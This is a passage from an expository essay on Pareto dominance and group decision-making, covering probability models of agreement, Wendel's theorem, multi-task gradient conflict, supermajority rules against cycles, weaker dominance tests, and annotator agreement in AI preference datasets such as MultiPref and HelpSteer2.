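PrefLib, an online library of preference data, contains many more elections. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, count 701, but only 165 of these have ten or more candidates and not too many ties. They add 7,582 more, most of which do not record opinions. The additions include weekly tennis rankings, daily music charts, and rankings of 216 cities by 12 measures of quality of life.

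Researchers usually describe such collections by comparing them with artificial elections. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) recommends using real data alongside several models of shared preferences, and keeping independent random preferences for comparison with earlier work. In *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026), a map places PrefLib's elections near the artificial ones they most resemble. Most of them lie between three models. In the Euclidean model, voters and candidates are points in a space of 2 to 10 dimensions, and voters prefer the nearer candidate. In the Mallows model, voters' rankings scatter around one central ranking. The third is an urn model like the one above, with a ball for every possible ranking. No real election on the map lies near the point for two opposed camps, so none is strongly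 polarized.

We can use the urn model to estimate how often dominance would rank a pair. Its "contagion" parameter, α, is usually defined as the number of balls added after each draw divided by the number in the urn at the start. Most PrefLib elections resemble urns with α between 0.2 and 0.5, though a few with large clusters of identical votes resemble urns with α up to 2. If the first k voters all prefer x to y, the next one agrees with probability (1/2 + kα)/(1 + kα). For α = 0.5 this equals (k+1)/(k+2), as in the two-ball urn, so the share of ranked pairs is again 2/(n+1).

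| People | Independent | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 5.7% | 18% | 55% |
| 100 | about 10^−30 | 0.03% | 2% | 31% |
| 1,000 | about 10^−301 | 1 in 900,000 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1 million | about 10^−301,030 | 4 in 100 trillion | 2 in a million | 3% |

Uniform p is therefore at the optimistic end of the range that covers most of these elections. The last row is an extrapolation, since a model that resembles an election with a few hundred voters may not resemble one with a million. The map also has an area with many real elections and no artificial ones, so the three models leave out some real patterns of preference.

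In all three models, the share of ranked pairs falls to zero as the number of people grows. The urn and Mallows models leave some chance of dissent on every pair. In the Euclidean model, the points equally far from two options form a line (or a plane, in three dimensions) through the midpoint between them. If the people fill the same region as the options, this midpoint is inside the region, so some people are closer to one option and some to the other.

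The result changes if the options range more widely than people's favourites. Suppose the residents of a large building have favourite temperatures spread evenly between 18 and 22 degrees, and the heating can be set anywhere from 14 to 26. Each resident prefers the setting nearer to their favourite, so everyone agrees which of two settings is better if the midpoint between them is below 18 or above 22. This happens for 44 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, however many residents there are. Everyone would rather have 20 degrees than 25, but dominance cannot settle the choice between any two settings from 18 to 22.

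### A single contrarian

Even when people broadly agree, one dissenter affects the Pareto test as much as half a million would. Suppose a million people rank 100 flats in the same order. Dominance ranks all 4,950 pairs and leaves one flat undominated. If one more person joins with the reverse ranking, dominance ranks no pairs and leaves all 100 flats undominated. The agreement index falls only from 1 to 0.999998.

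Even a newcomer who ranks the flats at random disagrees with the others on half of the pairs on average, which halves the share of pairs that dominance can rank. Twenty such people reduce it to about one in a million. Random rankers also enlarge the Pareto set. The million people with identical rankings count as one person, so with five random rankers they are equivalent to six people with independent preferences. By O'Neill's formula, about 59 of the 100 flats then remain undominated.

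In the model with two features, how much a newcomer reduces agreement depends on how far their weights are from everyone else's. A million people whose arrows lie in a 60-degree fan agree on 67 per cent of pairs, and adding another million in the same fan would not change that share. Adding one person whose arrow points 90 degrees beyond the edge of the fan widens it to 150 degrees and lowers the share to 17 per cent.

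Careless answers have the same effect as contrarian ones. Suppose p would be uniform if everybody answered carefully, but on each pair a random 1 per cent of people toss a coin instead. The recorded p then always lies between 0.5 and 99.5 per cent. For a hundred people, the share of pairs that dominance ranks falls from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent. For a thousand, it falls from 2,000 pairs in a million to 13, and for a million people it is about 10^−2,183. Without errors, the share declines slowly, as 2/(n+1), because some pairs have almost no recorded dissent, and a small rate of error removes all of those pairs.

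## Whether something better for everyone exists

Even when dominance ranks hardly any pairs, a long enough list may contain an option that everybody prefers to the status quo. How hard that option is to find depends on the search method.

### Proposing options at random

Suppose each person ranks the status quo above a share q of the options that somebody might propose, and their opinions of any proposal are independent. A random proposal then pleases one person with probability 1 − q and all n people with probability (1 − q)^n. The expected number of proposals until one pleases everybody is

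(1 − q)^(−n).

| Share of options worse than the status quo | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 38,000 | about 10^46 |
| 50% | 1,024 | about 10^30 | about 10^301 |

In the middle row, each person prefers nine options in ten to what they have. Ten such people need about three proposals to find one they all prefer, but a thousand could never get through enough proposals to find one. Three proposals would be enough for a million people only if each of them preferred all but about one option in a million to what they have.

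One person who is happy with the status quo can account for most of the length of the search, because the expected number of proposals is the product of 1/(1 − q) over everybody, where q is the share of options a person ranks below the status quo. If nine people rank the status quo above 10 per cent of the options and a tenth person ranks it above 99.9 per cent, the search takes about 2,600 proposals on average, compared with about three for the first nine alone. The search never ends if the status quo is already someone's favourite option.

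The second improvement is also much harder to find than the first. The accepted proposal falls at a random point among the options each person preferred to the old status quo, so each person's share of still better options shrinks to a random fraction of its previous size. For ten people, the product of these fractions is typically around e^−10, or 1 in 22,000. The group that needed three proposals for its first improvement would typically need tens of thousands for its second.

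When people share tastes, far fewer proposals are needed to find one that everyone prefers to the status quo. If the share of the population that prefers a proposal is equally likely to take any value, as in the two-ball urn, then on average one proposal in n + 1 wins over all n people. A thousand people then need about a thousand proposals, compared with 10^301 if each person decided by tossing a coin.

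### Small changes in several directions

Random proposals ignore what people could reveal about their preferences. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a flat with the heating at 20 degrees and quiet hours from 10 p.m. Ana would like the flat one degree warmer. Ben would like quiet hours to start an hour later. Carla would like the flat one degree cooler and quiet hours to start an hour later. On a chart of temperature against time, these preferences are arrows like the earlier ones for quiet and light, and a small change helps anyone whose arrow is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the change. Making the flat slightly warmer and starting quiet hours later, by two hours for every degree, helps all three.

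A small change that helps everyone exists exactly when all the arrows lie strictly on one side of some line through the status quo. (With three adjustable dimensions, the line becomes a plane, and mathematicians call the region on one side an open half-space.) If Carla instead wanted one degree cooler and an hour earlier, the three arrows would add up to zero, and so would the gains and losses from any small change. Nobody could then gain without somebody losing.

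Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, worked out how often random arrows leave room for a joint improvement. With n people and d dimensions, the probability is

2^(1−n) × [C(n−1,0) + C(n−1,1) + … + C(n−1,d−1)].

This is also the probability that n − 1 coin tosses produce fewer than d heads. In one dimension it reduces to the 2^(1−n) rule for pairs, since the only possible directions are forwards and backwards.

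| People | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.09% | 91% | 100% |
| 20 | 1 in 26,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 30 | 1 in 18 million | 3% | 97% |
| 40 | 1 in 14 billion | 0.05% | 50% |

A joint improvement is certain when there are no more people than dimensions, and it has an even chance when there are twice as many people as dimensions. *Aspects of a Phase Transition in High-Dimensional Random Geometry* describes this change as a phase transition, which becomes relatively sharper as the numbers grow. With a thousand dimensions, 1,800 people almost certainly have a joint improvement available, while 2,200 people have about one chance in 100,000 of having one.

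*Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko and Tarasov, 2026) states the theorem's two conditions in modern form. Reversing any set of arrows must leave the joint probabilities unchanged, so each person is as likely to want a change as its exact opposite. The arrows must also be in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. They don't have to be statistically independent or spread evenly over all directions.

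### Why the number of dimensions matters

The proof fixes the axis on which each of the n arrows lies and varies only which way the arrow points along it. Each arrow is equally likely to point either way, so all 2^n combinations are equally likely. The proof then counts the combinations that allow a joint improvement.

The line through the status quo at right angles to a person's axis separates the changes they like from those they dislike. These lines divide the chart into regions, and all the changes within one region have the same supporters and opponents. For each region, exactly one combination of arrows makes everybody a supporter, and different regions need different combinations, so there are as many favourable combinations as regions. On a flat chart, n lines through one point make 2n regions, so three people have a joint improvement in six of the eight combinations.

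In d dimensions the lines become flat surfaces with d − 1 dimensions. Call the number of regions R(n,d). When the last person's surface is added, it splits in two every region that it passes through. The other n − 1 surfaces cut the new one into R(n−1,d−1) pieces, one for each region that it splits. So

R(n,d) = R(n−1,d) + R(n−1,d−1).

With R(1,d) = 2 and R(n,1) = 2 as starting values, this gives twice the sum in Wendel's formula, and dividing by 2^n gives the probability. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) traces the count of regions to the nineteenth-century mathematicians Jakob Steiner and Ludwig Schläfli.

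The chance of joint improvement depends on the number of distinct preferences compared with the number of adjustable dimensions. People with identical arrows count as one, so a million people with 15 distinct arrows have the same chance as 15 people. If a million people all had different random arrows, they would need about 500,000 dimensions for an even chance. Going from one dimension to ten would raise the probability only from about 10^−301,030 to 10^−300,981.

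Dimensions count separately only if they affect people in different ways. Two dials that control the heating count as one dimension. Compensating people who lose from a change can add a dimension.

Wendel's result concerns changes from which everybody gains, which is stricter than Pareto dominance. The difference is large when people care about separate things. Suppose each of 20 people cares about only one of ten issues, chosen at random, and is equally likely to want more or less of it. Everybody can gain only if the people who care about each issue agree on it, and the probability of this is 0.05 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from Wendel's formula. *Convex hulls of random walks, hyperplane arrangements, and Weyl chambers* shows that the formula gives only an upper limit when the arrows are not in general position, as here. But a Pareto improvement requires only one issue on which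 those who care agree, since everyone else is indifferent to it, and the probability of that is over 99 per cent.

### Finding the direction

Even when an improvement is certain to exist, it can be hard to find by chance. Cover and Efron show that, when joint improvements exist, the expected share of directions that produce one is 1/R(n,d). For ten people and ten dimensions, this is one direction in 1,024, so trying directions at random would succeed as rarely as proposing options that each person likes with probability 1/2. Wendel's theorem helps only a group that knows everyone's arrows and can calculate a direction from them.

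Machine-learning researchers do this calculation when they train one model on several tasks. The model's parameters are the adjustable dimensions, and each task stands for one person. A task's gradient is the direction in which its error rises fastest, so the task's arrow points the opposite way. In *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Sener and Koltun (2018) averaged the arrows, choosing the weights that make the average shortest. If this average is longer than zero, a small step along it improves every task. If it is zero, no small step can, and researchers call the model Pareto stationary.

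In the example of the shared flat, the shortest average gives Ana's arrow 60 per cent of the weight, Carla's 40 per cent and Ben's none. It points towards 0.2 degrees warmer and 24 minutes later, the same direction as before. An equal average would only make the quiet hours later, which does not help Ana. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) notes the same problem in training language models, where a weighted sum of two objectives can miss a direction that improves both.

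An arrow's length affects which joint improvement the method chooses, but not whether one exists. If Ana's arrow were ten times longer, the shortest average would give it less weight. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this sensitivity to scale among the method's limitations. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) instead proposes a method that searches near the average gradient for the step that most helps the task that gains least.

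### Conflicting gradients

Researchers often measure how much tasks conflict by their gradient conflict rate, which *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) defines as the share of recorded training steps at which two tasks' gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. *Wav2Arrest 2.0* (2025) trained a model to predict cardiac arrest with four objectives, and every pair had a conflict rate of at least 40 per cent. In *TRINITY* (2026), the gradients of three video-analysis tasks conflicted early in training and then settled at nearly right angles to one another.

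Such figures don't show that joint improvement was impossible. Two gradients pointing in random directions are more than 90 degrees apart half the time, in any number of dimensions, but they rule out a joint improvement only if they are exactly opposite. Four tasks that share thousands of parameters can improve together whenever their gradients are linearly independent. *Wav2Arrest 2.0* attributes the difficulty of training on all four objectives at once to gradient conflict. But the training combined the objectives by weighting them, and a weighted step can harm one task even when another step would help all of them.

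Improvements that help every objective eventually run out. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022) assumes that the gradients are linearly independent except at Pareto stationary points, and proves that its method approaches such a point. The language models in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) have billions of parameters, far more than the number of objectives, but training can't necessarily keep improving every objective, because each joint improvement brings the model closer to a point where their gradients cancel out. Random directions are therefore a poor description of a status quo that somebody has already worked to improve.

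### Ideal points and the Pareto set

In the Euclidean model, voters prefer whichever option is nearer their favourite policy, which political scientists call their ideal point. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains that the Pareto set is then the convex hull of the ideal points. On a flat chart, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. It is also the set of policies that no proposal can defeat under unanimity rule. This is why every point inside the octagon was undominated in the many-objective search, and why residents whose favourite temperatures ranged from 18 to 22 degrees could not agree to leave any setting in that range.

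If the status quo is outside the hull, moving to the nearest point of the hull brings it closer to everyone's ideal. In the shared flat, Ana's ideal is 21 degrees and 10 p.m., Ben's is 20 degrees and 11 p.m., and Carla's is 19 degrees and 11 p.m. If a degree matters as much as an hour, the nearest point of their triangle is 20.2 degrees and 10:24 p.m. All three prefer it to the status quo, but any further change would make the flat worse for someone.

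If the status quo is inside the convex hull of people's ideal points, then whichever direction the group moves, at least one person's ideal point is level with the status quo or behind it. A move of any size in that direction takes that person further from their ideal. So in this model, if no small change helps everyone, no large one does either.

Wendel's odds apply to a status quo at the centre of opinion, with ideal points equally likely on opposite sides of it. But if the heating were at 26 degrees, turning it down to 22 would please every resident, however many there were. If there are no more people than dimensions, the hull has no volume, so almost every status quo can be improved for everyone. With two people on a flat chart, for example, the hull is the line segment between their ideal points.

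### Large steps

Outside this model, a group may have no small improvement available but still have a large one. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat between their two workplaces, and each wants to live closer to their own. Any small move lengthens someone's commute, but a flat beside an express station across town could shorten both. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* states more generally that a Pareto stationary model need not be Pareto optimal. The two conditions coincide more closely when errors are convex functions of the parameters, meaning roughly that the curves have a single valley. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* proves that its method reaches a Pareto optimal point in the convex case.

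Even when a joint improvement exists, it may not be worth having. If n arrows are at right angles to each other, the fairest small step gives each person only 1/√n of the gain from an equally large step in their own preferred direction, which is a tenth for 100 people and a thousandth for a million. The gain can be even smaller if the arrows lie along nearly the same axis but some point in opposite directions, because the only direction that helps everyone may then be almost at right angles to all of them.

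### Imprecise knowledge of preferences

The calculation also requires everyone's arrow, which for a million people and 500,000 dimensions means 500 billion numbers. A mistake about one person can turn an improvement into a loss. In *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019) consider a cautious planner who knows each ideal point only to within some distance and makes a change only if it would help everyone wherever their true ideals lie within that margin. The policies the planner must leave alone are then those in the convex hull widened by that distance on every side.

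The effect of this uncertainty grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If the hull is round and the margin of error is a tenth of its radius, the widened region has 2.6 times the volume of the hull in 10 dimensions and about 13,800 times the volume in 100. Extra dimensions make a joint improvement more likely to exist, but they also mean the planner has more to find out about each person.

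## Weaker tests that rank more pairs

Under Pareto dominance, a pair of options stays unranked if even one person loses while another gains. A group that finds this too strict can overrule a few people, ignore small losses, or roughly compare one person's gain with another's loss. To compare these approaches, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla score the five flats out of ten, in line with their earlier rankings.

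| Flat | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Pareto dominance ranks three of the ten pairs and leaves A, B and C undominated.

### Overruling a few people

One option k-dominates another if it is at least as good for k of the n people, and better for at least one of those k. When k equals n, this is Pareto dominance. For the three flatmates, setting k to 2 ranks all ten pairs and puts the flats in the order A, B, D, C, E.

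Using this test means accepting that a group may overrule n − k people, however much they lose. Ben gives C nine points and B two, but B still beats C because Ana and Carla prefer B. The number k must be more than half of n, or two options can k-dominate each other.

In a large group, allowing a fixed number of dissenters helps little. If each person is equally likely to prefer either option, allowing one dissenter multiplies the share of ranked pairs by n + 1. For 20 people, that raises it from 0.0002 to 0.004 per cent. Voting rules therefore usually require a share s of the people. If r is the smallest whole number that is at least s × n, the test ranks a pair with probability

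2^(1−n) × [C(n,r) + C(n,r+1) + … + C(n,n)],

which is twice the chance of getting at least r heads in n coin tosses. For 60 per cent of 100 people it is 5.7 per cent, compared with about 10^−30 for unanimity. But the proportion of heads settles near one half as the number of tosses grows, so any threshold above one half eventually ranks almost nothing.

The result is very different in the uniform-p model, where every number of supporters from 0 to n is equally likely. The share of ranked pairs is then 2(n − r + 1)/(n + 1), which approaches 2(1 − s) as n grows.

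| Required share | Preferences | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | independent, even odds | 75% | 5.7% | 3 in 10 billion | effectively zero |
| 60% | uniform p | 91% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | independent, even odds | 2% | 3 × 10^−17 | about 10^−161 | effectively zero |
| 90% | uniform p | 36% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | uniform p | 18% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |

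When a rule allows a fixed share of dissent, the distribution of opinion matters more than the number of people. Under uniform p, a 90 per cent threshold ranks a fifth of all pairs for both a thousand people and a million. In a large group, a threshold ranks the pairs on which the population's support for one option exceeds it. If three quarters of the population prefer the same option in every pair, a 70 per cent threshold ranks nearly every pair for a thousand people, while an 80 per cent threshold ranks almost none.

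Threshold tests are also little affected by the contrarians and careless answers that stop the Pareto test from ranking pairs. One person who reverses the ranking shared by a million others does not change the result. If a random 1 per cent of people toss a coin on each pair, the 90 per cent threshold still ranks about 19 per cent of pairs instead of 20.

### Cycles

The price of a threshold is that the resulting rankings may form a cycle, as they did for the three language models. Suppose the flatmates had these preferences over three flats instead:

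| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Ana and Carla prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A. Whichever flat they choose, two of the three prefer the same other flat. If they vote on A against B and then put the winner against C, they end up with C. If they start with B against C, they end up with A. The same happens with three blocs of a million people each, so having more voters doesn't solve the problem.

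With four flats, a series of two-to-one votes can make everybody worse off. Suppose Ana ranks the flats A, D, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them C, A, D, B, and Carla ranks them B, C, A, D. Starting from A, Ben and Carla vote to move to C, Ana and Carla then vote to move to B, and Ana and Ben vote to move to D. All three prefer A, where they started, to D.

### How large a majority prevents cycles

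The three-flat cycle has two-thirds support at every step. MacIver (2017) notes that the pattern extends to any number of options. If m equal blocs rank m options in the same circular order, each starting at a different option, then a share 1 − 1/m of the people prefers each option to the next. With ten options, each step of the cycle has 90 per cent support.

If ranking one option above another requires more than (m − 1)/m of the people to agree, no cycle among m options is possible. Each step of a cycle would have fewer than 1/m of the people against it, and a cycle has at most m steps, so at least one person would support every step. That person would prefer A to B, B to C and so on back to A, which no consistent ranking allows.

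*Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) proves that, with m options, at least one is certain to be undefeated, whatever people's preferences, only if the number of votes an option needs to defeat another exceeds (m − 1)/m of the group. For three flatmates and five flats, that means more than 2.4 votes, so all three must agree. A million people choosing among a million options would also need unanimity.

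High thresholds rank few pairs. For 100 options the bound is 99 per cent, and if p is uniformly distributed, a threshold that high ranks only about 2 per cent of the pairs.

Greenberg's version covers policies that vary continuously along d dimensions. It assumes that people's preferences are convex, which roughly means that a compromise between two policies is never worse than both of them. The required share must exceed d/(d + 1). That is more than half when only the heating is in question, more than two thirds for heating and quiet hours together, and more than about 91 per cent for ten dimensions.

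These bounds have to hold for every combination of preferences, including the contrived ones above. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that a 64 per cent majority rules out cycles if opinion meets two conditions. The first restricts each person's preferences, and the Euclidean model is the simplest case that satisfies it. The second requires the density of ideal points across the population to be concave, which roughly means that opinion has one broad peak and doesn't split into separate camps.

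The 64 per cent threshold comes from comparing the group with a person whose ideal point is the average of everybody's. If this average person prefers policy y to policy x, a straight line separates the average point from everyone who prefers x. When people's ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle, at most 5/9 of them, or 56 per cent, can lie on one side of a line through the average point. A line parallel to one edge reaches this maximum, because it cuts off a smaller triangle with (2/3)² = 4/9 of the area. With more dimensions the maximum rises towards 1 − 1/e, about 63.2 per cent, but never passes it. Any change with 64 per cent support therefore has the average person's support too, so such changes can't form a cycle if that person's ranking is consistent.

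The three blocs in the flats cycle violate the second condition, and their two-thirds majorities are larger than 64 per cent. Whether real opinion is concave is an empirical question that is hard to settle when there are many dimensions. The rule has a historical precedent. According to Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, the procedure that Venice developed in 1268 to elect its doge used a supermajority that agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

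The required majority also depends on the voting procedure. Greenberg's bounds apply when a challenger faces the status quo in a single vote, but in many legislatures, sponsors can amend or withdraw a proposal before the final vote. Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, model such a procedure with fully rational voters. If no voter is indifferent between options, a simple majority guarantees a stable policy, however many options there are, and every stable policy is Pareto optimal. If voters may be indifferent, the required majority rises with the number of options, but more slowly than in a single vote, and a simple majority still suffices for three options.

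### Long lists

Database researchers proposed k-dominance in 2006 as a way to shorten lists of undominated records. It can shorten them too much. Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011), in *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, give an example with five options and five criteria, where lower scores are better:

(1, 2, 2, 3, 3), (3, 1, 2, 2, 3), (3, 3, 1, 2, 2), (2, 3, 3, 1, 2), (2, 2, 3, 3, 1).

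Suppose five options are compared on five criteria, and each option beats all the others on one criterion, so none is dominated. Suppose also that the second option is at least as good as the first on four criteria, the third is at least as good as the second on four, and so on, with the first at least as good as the fifth on four. If being at least as good on four criteria is enough to eliminate another option, all five are eliminated.

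Hwang and colleagues prove that if the number of criteria is fixed and the criteria are independent, the expected number of options that survive k-dominance tends to zero as the list grows, for any k below n. Under full Pareto dominance, the expected number grows without limit. The table shows the expected number of survivors. The values for k = n − 1 come from their simulations.

| Criteria | 10,000 options, all criteria | 10,000 options, all but one | 100,000 options, all criteria | 100,000 options, all but one |
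|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 165 | 0.57 | 305 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 426 | 4.8 | 956 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 903 | 24 | 2,432 | 24 |
| 7 | 1,633 | 84 | 5,239 | 112 |
| 8 | 2,603 | 227 | 9,845 | 386 |

With five or six criteria, letting each comparison ignore one criterion cuts hundreds of candidates to a shortlist. With four criteria it usually leaves no candidates, and with eight it leaves hundreds. The number of criteria at which survivors go from almost none to many barely depends on the length of the list. It is three or four for lists of 16 to 19,682 options, and four or five for longer lists of up to about 4.3 billion.

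Cycles explain the empty lists. When three people choose by two-to-one votes, the expected number of three-option cycles among m options is m(m−1)(m−2)/108, or 6.7 for ten options and more than nine million for a thousand. Keeping options that only a few rivals beat does not solve the problem, because Hwang and colleagues prove that the number of these also tends to zero unless the number of rivals allowed grows with the list. Conflict between criteria makes this problem worse. When the options are ways of dividing a fixed sum, as in the earlier example, far more options survive the full Pareto test than under independence, but the expected number that survive k-dominance falls to zero exponentially fast.

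One can choose k based on how many options should remain. *A Survey of Skyline Query Processing* (2017) describes a query that finds the smallest k that leaves more than a chosen number of options. It also describes a version that gives criteria different weights. For people, that would mean giving some more votes than others.

### Grading options by their strongest opposition

An analyst can also leave k open and find the lowest value at which an option loses to no rival. Francesco di Pierro proposed this under the name "k-optimality". As Corne and Knowles explain it, an option is efficient of order z if it is undominated on every set of z criteria, and the lowest such z is its grade. Flat A is undominated for each pair of flatmates, but it is not everybody's favourite, so its grade is 2. Flat B loses to A if only Ana and Ben count, and C loses to A if only Ana and Carla count, so both have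 a grade of 3. The grades rank A above B and C, whereas Pareto dominance could not rank any of the three.

Corne and Knowles had found no efficient way to calculate the grades, and considered the method unusable beyond about 20 criteria. But an option is dominated on some set of z criteria exactly when a rival z-dominates it. Its grade is therefore one more than the largest number of criteria on which any rival is at least as good, ignoring rivals that are better on none. Calculating the grade takes one comparison with each rival, however many criteria there are. This also means that if nobody is indifferent, k-optimality is the same as the minimax rule, a voting method that picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

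In Corne and Knowles's travelling-salesperson tests, k-optimality was usually the second-best guide for the search, after average ranking. They also tested a rule that prefers whichever solution is better on more criteria. With ten or more criteria, this rule generally did worse than random choice, partly because it produced so many cycles that it often gave every solution in a random population the same rank.

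Like k-dominance, k-optimality depends on the number of objectors but not on how much they lose. There is always a best grade, but several options can share it. In the three-flat cycle, each flat has a rival that two of the three people prefer, so all three flats have a grade of 3.

A stricter standard requires an option to beat every rival by a given margin. In *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, Caizergues, de Panafieu and colleagues (2025) call a candidate an α-winner if, against each other candidate, more than a share α of voters prefer it. When α is one half, this is the Condorcet winner of voting theory. They assume that voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, in which every ranking is possible.

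As the electorate grows, the probability of being an α-winner tends to zero exponentially fast if the candidate's support in that distribution is below α against any rival, and to one if it exceeds α against every rival. If the support equals α against at least one rival and exceeds α against any others, the probability tends to a value between zero and one. Under independent random preferences, each of three candidates has about a 30 per cent chance of being the Condorcet winner, but for any α above one half, the chance of being an α-winner tends to zero as the electorate grows.

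In one of their examples, a Mallows model with three candidates, 24 per cent of voters prefer the last candidate in the central ranking to the first. By their formula, each additional voter cuts the last candidate's chance of being the Condorcet winner by about 16 per cent. As in the table of thresholds, large numbers make the result more certain but not harder to reach.

### Ignoring small losses

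One option epsilon-dominates another if it is at most a small amount ε worse for anyone. With ε set at one point, flat A epsilon-dominates B, because Carla loses only one point, and B epsilon-dominates E, because Ben loses only one. Epsilon-dominance ranks five of the ten pairs and leaves A and C undominated. A does not epsilon-dominate C because Ben would lose two points by moving from C to A.

Several optimization algorithms use this test, including some that *Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* lists. The test lets an algorithm keep one of several nearly identical designs and discard the rest. Applying it to people requires more information than their rankings, because somebody has to decide how large a loss is negligible and whether a point means the same to everyone.

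Unlike a threshold, epsilon-dominance lets any one person block a change that would lower their score by more than ε, so it still ranks fewer pairs as people are added. If people's scores are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10, two options are within a point of each other for a given person 19 per cent of the time. With ε = 1, those cases count as indifference (t = 0.19 in the earlier formula), and the test ranks 1.1 per cent of pairs for ten people, compared with 0.2 per cent under full dominance. For a hundred people, the proportion of pairs it ranks is about 10^−22.

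The test could also approve a series of changes that each take one point from Carla until she has none left. Approved changes can even form a cycle. Suppose three options give Ana, Ben and Carla scores of (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0). Moving from the first to the second gives Ana two points, moving from the second to the third gives Ben two, and moving from the third back to the first gives Carla two. The other two flatmates lose one point each in every move, and all three moves pass the test.

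### Comparing gains and losses within limits

In 1970 Sen proposed partial comparability, a middle way between refusing to compare people's gains and losses and adding them up exactly. We accept a range of possible weights for each person's welfare, and rank one option above another only if its weighted total is higher for every combination of weights in the range. Sen's example was Nero playing his fiddle while Rome burned. We can be sure that the fire reduced the Romans' total welfare, including Nero's, without knowing exactly how much of the others' misery his pleasure offset.

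Suppose one person's point might be worth up to w times another's. The least favourable weights for a change give the losers w and the gainers 1, so the test approves the change if the total gain is more than w times the total loss. If w is 1, the test compares plain sums of scores, which ranks every pair except exact ties. As w grows without limit, the test becomes the Pareto test.

Moving from flat B to flat A, Ana gains one point, Ben gains five and Carla loses one, so the gains are six times the losses. The ratio for moving from C to A is also six. Flat A therefore beats every other flat as long as nobody's point is worth as much as six times anybody else's. With w at 2, the test ranks eight of the ten pairs. B and C remain unranked because Ben would lose seven points in a move from C to B while the others gained twelve, and C and D remain unranked for a similar reason.

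| Test | Pairs ranked | Flats left undominated |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | 3 of 10 | A, B, C |
| Epsilon-dominance, one point | 5 of 10 | A, C |
| Partial comparability, factor of two | 8 of 10 | A |
| Two of three must agree | 10 of 10 | A |

Partial comparability can never produce a cycle, because each option has one total under any fixed set of weights, and a cycle would require an option's total to be higher than itself. In the epsilon-dominance cycle above, each move gives one person two points and takes two in total from the others, so none of the moves passes the test when w is 2.

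If everybody who gains or loses does so by the same amount, partial comparability is equivalent to requiring a majority of more than w/(w + 1). A factor of two then requires more than two thirds of the people, and a factor of nine more than 90 per cent. If preferences are independent with even odds, a factor of two ranks about 0.09 per cent of pairs for a hundred people, and the share tends to zero as the group grows. If p is instead uniformly distributed, the share approaches 2/(w + 1), which is two thirds of all pairs when w is 2.

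The two tests can give different results when gains and losses differ in size. If 90 people in 100 each gain one point from a change and the other ten each lose 20, the change passes a 90 per cent threshold, although total losses are more than twice total gains. It fails partial comparability for any w, but a group can use that test only if it can collect meaningful scores and agree on a limit for w.

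## How often people agree about AI responses

Developers train chatbots partly by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. Most of these datasets can't show how often everybody agrees, because only one person judged each pair or the publishers released only a combined verdict. A few record the separate choices of several people, and these small panels are the most direct evidence of how often Pareto dominance could rank two AI answers.

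### Panels that judged the same answers

Two such datasets date from 2024. For MultiPref, four people from a pool of 189 English speakers compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. For HelpSteer2, three to five people from a pool of about 1,000 American workers scored each answer from 1 to 5, so the gap between a person's scores for two answers shows which one they preferred.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements and counted the pairs of responses on which judges preferred different answers, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight. Judges disagreed in this way on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. On 11 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2's, at least one judge strongly preferred each answer.

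A clash leaves a pair unranked, so dominance ranks at most 61 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 76 per cent in HelpSteer2. The true shares are lower because these figures include pairs that everybody regarded as a tie and pairs with mild preferences on both sides.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) counts matching labels in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1 per cent of the pairs. On 27.6 per cent of the pairs, the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but on 23.6 per cent of those, the two groups gave different labels. All four judges therefore gave the same label on about 21 per cent of the pairs. The Pareto test is more lenient than this count, because someone who thinks two answers are about the same doesn't block a ranking.

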